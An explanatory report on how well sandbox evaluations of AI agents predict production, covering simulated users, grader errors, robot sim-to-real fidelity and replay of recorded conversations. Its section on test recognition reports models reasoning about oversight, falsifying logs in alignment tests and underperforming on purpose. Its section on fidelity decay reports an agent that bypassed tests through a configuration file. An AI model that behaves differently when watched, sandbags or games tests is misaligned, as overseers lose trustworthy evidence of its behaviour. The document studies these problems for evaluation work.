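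Making the simulated customer more lifelike is difficult. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it expressed too much uncertainty and no more emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were also not consistently better at playing customers.

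### Which way the error runs

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a GPT-4o agent on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0 per cent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 per cent with GPT-4o, 71.3 per cent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each figure is an average of three runs, and the runs at both extremes had a standard deviation of more than 3 points, so the exact size of the nine-point spread is uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, since Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing the customer, or τ-bench may have been in its training data. Even so, a team that reported only one of the two extreme results would not have known that the other was possible.

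Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks for their study with people. They had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and they picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. This selection fixed the simulated success rate at 50 per cent, so results on these 18 tasks can't be compared with the figures for all 115.

When participants from the United States played the customers in the subset, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, within 5 points of the simulated figure. The ECE was about three times as large as that gap, at 0.151, because the simulation understated success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderate ones. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 per cent.

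The result for the hardest tasks needs some caution, because the same simulated runs were used both to sort the tasks by difficulty and to make the comparison. An agent with a true success rate of one in four on a task will still fail all five runs nearly a quarter of the time. Some of the "0 per cent" tasks probably scored that low by chance and would have looked easier on a second try with any customer. Chance can't explain the result for the moderate tasks in the same way. The average across all the retail tasks was about 68 per cent, so tasks that scored 60 per cent should, if anything, have come out slightly easier when repeated, but they came out much harder.

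Together, the two papers suggest that simulated customers overstate an agent's performance more often than they understate it. Most of the general-purpose models overstated it in the larger study, and the smaller study found a net overstatement of about 5 points. The papers used different agents and tasks, and Zhou and colleagues' index uses unsigned errors, so it can't confirm or refute the reversal on hard tasks. If that reversal is real, the direction of the overall error depends on the mix of cases, and if a shop's customers mostly bring hard cases, its agent might do better than the sandbox predicted.

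Researchers also disagree about why some simulated users produce lower scores than others. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that user models trained on real conversations substantially lower an assistant's apparent performance, and takes this as a sign that cooperative simulators were hiding the assistant's weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tested four models specialised for playing users or sounding human, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A low score can therefore result from a simulated user that behaves realistically or from one that plays its role badly.

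An average over all customers can hide large differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most of their nine groups, which were divided by age, dialect and country. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulation also matched real results less closely for the second group, with an ECE of 0.203 against 0.117. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success was almost 19 percentage points. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

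Small changes to the simulated customer's instructions also changed the results. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to use polite phrases sparingly, success on the 18 tasks fell from 50.0 to 46.7 per cent and 11 tasks changed difficulty level. The match with people improved for some groups and got worse for others.

In both studies, the customers were paid participants playing a part from a brief, so the studies measured how simulated users differ from role-players. The further difference between role-players and real customers in production is unknown. A participant has no faulty product and loses no money if the agent gets it wrong, which may make her more patient than a real customer. She may also make more mistakes. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, they blamed the customer alone for 62.2 per cent of the failures with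 people and 40.0 per cent of those with simulated users. Some of the participants' mistakes may have come from misreading the brief, which a real customer doesn't need because she knows what she ordered and what she wants.

Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen the human conversations and discarded those in which the participant seemed to play the part badly. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The screening may have removed some of the most awkward customers, the kind a sandbox is most likely to lack.

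### When the grader is wrong

The people in Zhou and colleagues' study also judged whether the agent had done what they wanted, and their judgements often differed from the results of τ-bench's grading script. They rated the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the script marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it marked as passes.

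Both the script and the participant can be wrong. The script accepts only one final state of the database, so it can fail a sensible alternative, and earlier audits had found faults in some of the tasks. But participants aren't responsible for enforcing the shop's rules, so a customer who gets a refund she wasn't owed will probably say that everything went well.

Language model graders have biases of their own. GPT-5.1 gave slightly lower ratings than people did for task completion, but much higher ratings for how the conversation felt. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, its ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than theirs.

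A better check would use people who know the standard the work has to meet. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a check for software in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects, in which a model writes a code change and automatic tests decide whether it works. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what wrote them. METR's main analysis covers the changes that passed the tests.

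Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted long ago. They would have merged only 68 per cent. METR treated that figure as the most any author could expect and divided the models' results by it. If the maintainers would merge 34 per cent of a model's changes, for instance, its adjusted score is 50 per cent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the score from the tests was 24 points higher than the score from the maintainers, compared with 35 points higher without the adjustment.

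The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes about as often as good human-written ones. If the maintainers recognised some of the old changes and approved them for that reason, the 68 per cent would be too high, and the adjustment could make the models look worse than they are.

Some of the rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR also tried a looser standard, counting any change the maintainers thought was at least 80 per cent of the way to acceptable. The gap was about the same, so it isn't only due to maintainers being strict about final details.

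The study measures first drafts. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after review and resubmit it. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. A software team that reviews every change and returns it to the agent might accept far more in the end, but its reviewers would have to spend time on this. The refund shop could do the same by having staff approve each payment. If the agent pays without approval, nobody can send its decision back for correction before the money goes out.

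The study has other limits. It covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally have. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

Graders also sometimes reject good work. In a small side check, METR reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found an acceptable change for only one problem. Such errors are far more common in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests fail correct work because they require details that the instructions never mention. Others barely check the requested feature and let incomplete work through.

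The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those 80 points, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes are weak evidence that it can do the job, however it achieved them.

The shop can estimate both kinds of error if its staff regrade a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures. Suppose the script passed 88 per cent of the sandbox cases, and the staff find that 10 per cent of the passes were wrong and 20 per cent of the failures were fine (all invented figures). The corrected success rate is 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.20, or about 82 per cent. This corrects only the grader's errors, and the rate still comes from invented cases in which a language model plays the customers.

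### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), the technical paper behind OpenAI's replay method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how recognisable various tests are to GPT-5.2. They collected records of the model in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations and traditional tests, then asked a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 whether each record came from real use or a test.

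In each group of traditional tests, the fresh copy classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records as tests. It also classified 5.38 per cent of production conversations and 5.12 per cent of replayed ones as tests. Many of its mistakes on production traffic seemed to involve people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and if it does, it may not act any differently. Williams and colleagues therefore used other language models to check the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also checked for "metagaming", a broader category that OpenAI had described in March 2026 as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story. Reasoning about whether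 hidden checks will run on the code counts as metagaming, even if the model takes no view on whether the task is real. They used the same monitoring models to judge how much the metagaming had affected GPT-5.2's decisions.

| Source of the record | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming | Judged effect of metagaming on decisions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
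| Production conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% | 0.05 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% | 50.5 |
| Tests for exploiting flawed scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% | 72.7 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% | 9.47 |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% | 6.52 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% | 0.25 |
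| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% | 0.53 |

GPT-5.2 could recognise the mathematics problems as a test almost every time, but it hardly ever reasoned about oversight while solving them. The tests for scheming, which check whether a model will deceive or sabotage, were just as recognisable but prompted far more reasoning about oversight.

The figure of 26.80 per cent for scheming tests combines fifteen tests with very different rates. Nearly all of the mentions of an alignment test come from one test about sabotaging safety research, which supplied more than half of the records and had a rate of 43.68 per cent. The rate was zero in eight of the other fourteen tests. A team can't assume that the rate in its own sandbox will be close to the combined figure.

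The comparison between tests and production was also partly a comparison between different kinds of task. The production records were ChatGPT conversations without coding sessions or attached files, while many of the tests were long programming tasks. The fresh copy seemed to rely heavily on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Real programmers sometimes ask for files like that, so production traffic from a coding product might have looked more like a test. The refund sandbox could easily contain similar clues. In Seshadri and colleagues' version of τ-bench, for example, customers gave email addresses at example.com, a domain reserved for examples.

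It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. The last column of the table records what a monitor concluded from reading the model's reasoning, not the result of an experiment that hid the clues. OpenAI's work on an earlier model, o3, found that awareness of alignment tests affected how often that model misbehaved. But the March 2026 post also describes cases where changes in reasoning did not match changes in behaviour. In one test, the model submits private answers to a survey about its own upgrades and must then give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. During part of training, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight, while its rate of misaligned actions rose and fell with no significant net change.

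In another test, the model can falsify a log to hide readings above a permitted limit. From late in that stretch of training to the model's release, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its reasoning down. In the second case, a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss the problem.

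### Propensity and competence

Recognising a test is likely to distort measures of propensity more than measures of competence. A propensity test measures whether the model will do the right thing when it is usually able to. A refund agent that suspects the angry customer is fake can follow the rules this time, but that suspicion won't help it spot a forged photograph if it lacks the skill.

The figures fit this expectation. GPT-5.2 recognised capability tests as easily as alignment tests, but it never mentioned an alignment test while working on capability tests, and the judged effect on its decisions was much smaller. Similarly, while OpenAI was training o3, mentions of alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in alignment tests but stayed at zero in capability tests.

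Recognising a test can affect competence scores too. GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading or oversight in 29 per cent of its SWE-Bench attempts. A model that reasons about what the hidden tests will check may write code that passes them without solving the underlying problem. METR's maintainers rejected some changes with this fault, though test awareness may not have been the cause. A model can also deliberately underperform. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will block its deployment, and the released version of o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8 per cent of attempts.

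None of this work compared a model's scores on recognisable and unrecognisable versions of the same competence test, so the size of the distortion is unknown. Ability and behaviour are also hard to separate for the refund agent, because production competence includes keeping to the refund rules when a customer shouts. Its 88 per cent score covers both finding the right order and refusing to pay, and the team has more reason to doubt the results on refusals.

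## Environment fidelity: what it is, how to measure it and how to track it

Simulated customers, faulty graders and obvious test clues all make a sandbox differ from production, but the refund shop can't tell from a list of these differences how far to trust its results. The team could keep removing them one at a time, for example by adding typing errors to the customers' messages, copying the payment provider's error codes and filling the order database with half-finished records. This would raise environment fidelity, which is how closely a test environment matches production in the respects that affect results. The goal is to raise predictive fidelity, which is how well sandbox results predict production results, but a sandbox can become more lifelike without predicting any better.

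### Realistic simulators that predict badly

Robotics researchers met this problem early because they often test programs in simulated rooms before risking a real robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argued for judging simulators mainly by how well they predict real-world results, and only secondarily by how real they look. They scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles and loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator. They then ran nine navigation programs between the same points in the real room and its simulated copy.

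In simulation, with settings close to those of a 2019 competition, nearly all the programs reached almost every goal, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between the simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Part of the cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas a real robot would stop. The programs had learned by trial and error to use this sliding to cut corners, and the simulator counted their routes as straight-line paths through places where no robot could go.

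Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with sliding off and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844. Real robots never turn by exactly 30 degrees, so the simulator was less realistic with perfect movement, yet it predicted better. The researchers suspect that their model of the errors didn't match the robot's actual errors, and adding a realistic feature can make a simulator less predictive if the feature is modelled wrongly.

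Resemblance still mattered in other respects. Deleting 5 per cent of the triangles that made up the scanned room reduced the correlation by 23 per cent.

Newer simulators generate video of what a robot's cameras would see after each movement. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such video models on a small set of recordings of a robot pushing objects. Two of the methods produced plausible videos in which the robot followed its commands less faithfully. Similarly, a simulated customer could write exactly like a real one but ignore what the agent had asked. The reverse also happens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on the User-Sim Index but gave a good estimate of how often an agent succeeded with people.

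### Four measures and one example

To measure predictive fidelity, a team needs results for the same agents in both settings. Suppose the shop has run four agents in its sandbox and then in production. The figures are invented.

| Agent | Sandbox success | Production success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| B | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| C | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| D | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
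| Average | 82.5% | 58.75% | 23.75 points |

Let Sᵢ be agent *i*'s success rate in the sandbox and Rᵢ its success rate in production. S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all N agents. Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

r = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²]

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. For these agents, it is 487.5 divided by the square root of 325 × 818.75, or about 0.945. The formula uses only distances from the averages, so adding 10 points to every sandbox score would leave r unchanged.

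Rank correlation looks only at the order. If dᵢ is the difference between agent *i*'s two ranks and there are no ties, the usual version, Spearman's, is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

B ranks above C in the sandbox but below it in production. Each moves by one rank, so Σ dᵢ² = 2 and ρ = 0.8.

Rank correlation treats every swap of neighbours alike, whether they are 1 point apart in reality or 40. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposed mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, to take the size of the mistake into account, because swaps between nearly equal robots are often just noise in the real tests. For each pair of agents, the violation vᵢⱼ is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulation puts them in the wrong order and zero if it doesn't. MMRV takes each agent's worst violation and averages these over the agents:

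MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

B and C are 5 points apart in production, so each has a worst violation of 5, while A and D have none. The MMRV is (0 + 5 + 5 + 0) / 4, or 2.5 points. An MMRV of zero would mean the order was entirely right.

Average bias is the mean of Sᵢ − Rᵢ, here 23.75 points. Unlike the other three measures, it shows whether the sandbox overstates the agents' performance. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so a team should also look at the individual differences.

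The shop could safely use this sandbox to pick an agent. It correctly ranks D first and A last, and its only error is to rank B above C, which settles 5 percentage points more requests in production. But the shop wants an agent that settles at least 85 per cent of live requests. Although B and D both reach 85 per cent in the sandbox, none of the four agents does in production.

The shop could try to correct for the bias. Subtracting 23.75 points from every score would be too little for A and B and too much for C and D, so a fitted line is better. The best fit to the four pairs is R = 1.5 × S − 65, which gives the refund agent, with its sandbox score of 88 per cent, a production forecast of 67 per cent. But the line is based on only four agents, so the standard 95 per cent range for that forecast runs from about 34 to 100 per cent. Even with a correlation of 0.945, the shop still couldn't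 tell whether its new agent would meet the threshold.

### One simulator, several answers

A simulator's fidelity depends on the question and on the systems under test, though people often treat it as a fixed property. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) provides the clearest evidence. It compared three simulators with the same real robot, testing five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Roboticists call such models policies.

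The policies attempted nine tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a box. The researchers varied the appearance and layout of the scene, the wording of the instruction, and the object to be handled. They then checked whether the five policies ranked in the same order in each simulator as on the real robot.

| Simulator | Rank correlation: appearance | Layout | Wording | Unseen objects | Average r | Average MMRV |
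|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 6.0 points |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.402 | 12.8 points |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.785 | 3.0 points |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly for reworded instructions. For changes in appearance, its ranking had no relation to the real one, and it placed the best real policy fourth. A team that relied on its average correlation of 0.725 would trust its rankings too little for reworded instructions and too much for changes in appearance.

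The choice of measure also matters. On changes in appearance, SIMPLER had a slightly higher rank correlation than REALM (0.7 against 0.6), but the policies it misranked differed more in real-world performance, so its MMRV was worse, at 10.2 points against REALM's 4.6. A team choosing a policy would lose less performance by relying on REALM.

These figures are uncertain because each success rate comes from at most 45 real-robot attempts, five for each combination of policy, task and type of change. A rate near 50 per cent is accurate only to within about 15 percentage points either way, so some of the apparent ranking mistakes may come from chance in the real-robot trials.

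A simulator can also suit some policies better than others. *AutoEval* (2025) found that one policy, Open-π₀, did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting a toy eggplant in a sink but usually succeeded on the real robot. In *SimFoundry* (2026), Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues built simulated scenes from video of real ones and compared their system with another simulator, PolaRiS. Across seven tasks, their simulator had a mean correlation of 0.911, more than 0.59 higher than that of PolaRiS. They didn't adapt the policies to either simulator, but PolaRiS is designed for policies that have first had a little training on its own simulated data, and it predicts better when they have. A team willing to adapt its policies might therefore see a smaller difference.

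Ranking is only one use of a sandbox. A team also wants to know which weakness to fix first. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* measures this by comparing a policy's success under one type of change with its best and worst results:

sensitivity = (best success − success under this change) / (best success − worst success)

The most damaging change scores 1 and the least damaging scores 0. Averaged over the policies, unseen objects scored 1.00 on the real robot, layout 0.68, wording 0.24 and appearance 0.01. REALM reproduced the extremes, with 1.00 for unseen objects and 0.00 for appearance. VLA-Arena gave layout 1.00 and unseen objects 0.30, so its users might spend months on layouts when unseen objects were the bigger problem. The refund shop would make the same mistake if angry customers caused most failures in its sandbox but missing parcels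 caused most of the live ones.

The study concludes that the simulator's overall realism matters more than whether each object matches its real counterpart. When the researchers replaced REALM's banana with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber, the success rates changed but the order of the policies didn't. This is good evidence that the exact object mattered little for ranking policies on that task. The broader conclusion is less secure because the three simulators differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the feature responsible.

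### What stands behind a correlation of 0.989

Robotics offers the best evidence on predictive fidelity because researchers can run the same policy in a simulator and on a real robot in the same afternoon. They also have a strong incentive to find out whether simulation predicts real performance, because it can save so much time. Tests that took Kadian and colleagues 40.5 hours on a robot took less than a minute in simulation. Some of the correlations between simulated and real results are very high. Jeon and colleagues report the highest one cited here, from comparing RoboWorld with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robot tests.

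Eight policies ran inside a video model, starting from the opening camera images of RoboArena's tests. GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, marked each of the 4,186 resulting videos from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The policies' average marks had a correlation of 0.989 with their leaderboard scores, and a rank correlation of 0.970.

The correlation depends on the scoring. When Jeon and colleagues counted successes instead of marks out of five, it was 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it was 0.944 for marks and 0.876 for successes. All four correlations are high, but they come from the same eight policies, and the headline figure is the highest of the four. To find out how well the best method works, the researchers would have to apply it to policies that weren't used in the comparison.

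Eight policies is also a small sample. By a standard approximation, the correlation of 0.989 is compatible with a true value between about 0.94 and 0.998, and the correlation of 0.901 for plain successes is compatible with one between about 0.54 and 0.98. Many studies compare fewer policies. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) assessed its simulator with four policies and 20 real attempts per configuration, and SimFoundry compared only three types of policy on three of its seven tasks. With four agents, as in the shop's example, a sandbox that ordered them at random would achieve a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the true order one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders meet that threshold.

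The spread of ability matters as much as the number of policies. In an invented example, a simulator's score for each agent is the agent's real success rate plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, r will be about 0.97. If they have a standard deviation of 3 points, r will be about 0.51, although the simulator is equally accurate in both cases. A test that includes both very weak and very strong agents will therefore make almost any simulator look good.

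Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, report a strong correlation between simulated and real-world performance across several tasks and training checkpoints (copies of a policy saved during training). Early checkpoints are usually much weaker than finished policies, so the result supports using the simulator to see whether training is working. But a buyer comparing two finished policies needs evidence from policies that perform similarly.

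Pooling tasks can have a similar effect, because a simulator can have a high pooled correlation just by reproducing which tasks are easy and which are hard. *H2RBench* (2026) computes its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, which gives more data points than a single task would. In an invented example, agent X succeeds 90 per cent of the time on an easy task in reality and agent Y 80 per cent, but their rates are swapped in the simulator. On a hard task, their real rates are 20 and 10 per cent, and these are swapped too. The pooled correlation is 0.96, although the simulator ranks the agents in the wrong order on both tasks. *H2RBench* guards against this by also reporting MMRV, which compares methods within each task and would be 10 points in the example.

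Researchers can also tune a simulator to the systems they use to judge it. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings by comparing each with the real results of the same nine programs, so 0.844 probably overstates how well the simulator would predict a tenth. Turning off sliding had a physical justification, which makes that part of the gain more believable than the choice of a particular noise level. Besides success, the researchers used a score from 0 to 1 that rewards short paths. In their table, the nine programs average 0.57 on the real robot, 0.67 in the original simulator and 0.52 in the tuned one. Tuning improved the simulator's ranking of the programs, but the simulator went from overestimating this score to slightly underestimating it.

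The same caution applies to the recipe in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, which gives the policies a little training in REALM before testing them there. This raised the average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and halved the MMRV to 1.5 points. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it was worse than with no extra training at showing which changes hurt them most. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. Some adaptation plausibly helps, since a policy may fail in a simulator just because the graphics are unfamiliar. The number ten is less likely to carry over, because the researchers found it with the same five policies and the same real tests.

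None of these correlations can show how well a policy performs in absolute terms. If a judge overrates every policy by the same amount, the correlation doesn't change. In a check of about 100 RoboWorld videos, the language model's scores averaged about one point higher than people's on a five-point scale. It sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved.

The correlation also covers only the places where real tests exist. Jeon and colleagues edited the opening images to show a spacecraft, a mine tunnel, an operating room and other extreme settings, and found a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. They suggest that RoboWorld could be used to evaluate policies safely before they go to such places. But nobody had tested the policies in the real settings. The result shows that changing the scenery hardly changed the ranking inside the simulator, but the ranking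 might change a great deal in a real mine.

The real-world tests in these studies usually take place in a controlled laboratory. Kadian and colleagues used a single room and warned against treating it as a measure of how well the programs navigate in general. The refund shop's equivalent of the real robot is production, where customers lose money when an agent is wrong. The shop therefore can't collect paired sandbox and production results nearly as freely, and it has none if it has never deployed an agent.

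### A fidelity record for the refund sandbox

Small settings that people don't usually think of as part of a test can change its result. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a service at Amazon that creates sandboxes for training coding agents. They ran the SWE-bench Verified tests on 500 of the benchmark's reference solutions, all supposedly correct, and repeated the tests on identical code under different conditions. Fifteen solutions received different verdicts, including eleven when the sandbox had no outgoing internet access.

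A team can keep track of such settings in a fidelity record, a short document stored with every sandbox result. For the refund shop, part of it might look like this, with invented entries:

| Entry | Sandbox | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Tool versions | Payment stand-in copies version 4.2 | Payment provider runs version 4.3 |
| Data snapshot | Orders as of 1 September | Live orders |
| Case mix | 80% routine, 20% hard | 50% routine, 50% hard in August |
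| Errors and delays | Parcel look-ups never fail and take 0.1 seconds | 3% fail, and one in twenty takes over 8 seconds |
| Permissions | Agent can refund any amount | Agent can refund up to 50 euros |

Listing the properties of the sandbox and production side by side shows where they differ. The team can correct for some differences by reweighting the test results to match the live case mix. Others need new tests, such as one in which a parcel look-up fails, because an agent that has never handled that failure may tell a customer that her parcel doesn't exist.

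The record should also list known omissions, such as gift recipients and customers who write twice about the same order. It should state what the sandbox has been good for testing, and on which agents. The shop might write that the sandbox can rank refund agents on ordinary requests, but that nobody has checked its results on fraud. The last paired comparison should appear next to this, with its date, the four agents, the correlation (0.945), the MMRV (2.5 points) and the bias (23.75 points). If there has been no comparison, the entry should be "none", which is more useful to a manager than a page about how realistic the simulated customers are.

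Finally, the team should decide in advance which events require a new comparison. For the shop, these could be a new model or harness, a change in the refund rules, a new version of the payment system, or a shift of more than 10 percentage points in the share of hard cases. The team should also repeat the comparison after a set time, such as three months, in case something has changed without anyone noticing.

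Somebody has to check that the entries are true. In one live test at Amazon, six sandboxes were labelled as having no outgoing internet access, but all six reached the internet. Only one modified version of the software installed the block. Yan and colleagues now run a small program inside each grading sandbox to compare settings such as network access, memory, time limit and time zone with their declared values. The program doesn't check settings that nobody declared.

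They also identify each sandbox's software image by a digest, a code computed from its contents. The digest changes when the image changes, whereas a name such as "latest" can stay the same. Before training begins, they confirm that each task's reference solution passes and that an empty one fails. They rejected two tasks because the empty solution passed. The shop could run a similar check by confirming that an agent that never replies scores zero.

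These checks make sandbox runs comparable with each other, but a team can reproduce an unrealistic test perfectly. Only the paired comparison tests whether the sandbox resembles production.

### How fidelity decays

A paired comparison shows how closely the sandbox matched production when the comparison was run, but the match can worsen later if production changes and the sandbox doesn't. Suppose that in October the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the sandbox. The grading script now fails an agent that correctly refuses a request made after 20 days, and passes one that still follows the old rule. If a tenth of the sandbox cases fall between the two limits, the agent that applies the new rule loses up to 10 percentage points.

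A wrong rule like this one is easy to find once someone looks, but gradual changes are harder to notice because each day's requests look much like the previous day's. The shop may start selling furniture and find a year later that most of its claims concern damage in transit. The record therefore needs dated figures for the case mix and error rates in both production and the sandbox.

Fidelity also falls when developers optimise agents against the simulator. Habitat's programs learned to slide along walls because the training rewarded it, so the simulator became a poor predictor of real-world performance for the programs that had trained in it most. Coding agents exploit similar flaws. Yan and colleagues mention an earlier agent that used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, and their system now leaves such files out when it collects an agent's work.

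This can happen even if the shop doesn't train a model. Suppose its simulated customer always accepts store credit, and the script counts that as a settled case. If a developer repeatedly rewrites the agent's instructions and keeps whichever version scores best, the agent will end up offering everyone store credit, which real customers would refuse.

Even without such a loophole, picking the best of many versions inflates the score. If a developer tests 40 versions on 200 cases each, and every version has a true sandbox success rate of 80 per cent, the best one will score about 86 per cent by luck alone. (These figures are invented and assume that the versions' results are independent.) Retesting the best version on new cases removes this error but not the store-credit problem.

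The shop can separate the two kinds of decay by keeping one old agent unchanged and periodically testing it in both settings. Suppose that in June this agent succeeded in 80 per cent of sandbox cases and 60 per cent of live ones. If in October it still succeeds in 80 per cent of sandbox cases but only 50 per cent of live ones, live work has become harder in a way that the sandbox does not reproduce. If its results are still 80 and 60 per cent while a new agent gets 92 and 61, the team has probably fitted the new agent to the sandbox. The drawback is that the shop must keep giving some real customers to an agent it knows is worse than its staff.

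## Replaying recorded production cases: how well it predicts

Replaying recorded requests lets the refund shop test an agent without letting it serve customers. The results should predict production well if next month's requests resemble the recorded ones and the rebuilt tools behave as the live ones would. Williams and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT by forecasting how often a new model would misbehave and then counting how often it did.

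### From old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. For GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, it works like this:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, cuts each conversation there and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
2. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
3. Language models grade the replies for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The team freezes the graders' instructions and the resulting rates, which are the forecast.
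4. After the release, the same graders go through real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the team compares the two sets of rates.

Because the messages are a random sample, the rate of a misbehaviour in the replay directly estimates its rate in production. OpenAI's older tests instead use difficult prompts, collected because earlier models had answered them badly, so a failure rate of 10 per cent on them is compatible with almost any rate in ordinary use.

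The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to falsely claiming to have finished work. They left out conversations with attached files. If the shop did the same, it would lose every request that came with a photograph.

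### Forecasts against outcomes

It is easiest to forecast whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with the difficult prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content in three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts in 7. For GPT-5.4 alone, replay was correct in 4 out of 4 cases and the difficult prompts in 2 out of 4.

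Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremism. All four models passed every extremism prompt, so the prompts predicted no change, but the production rate changed every time. This is a real weakness, since a test that every model passes can't show which is worse. Without extremism, though, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10, which is a much less impressive lead with so few cases.

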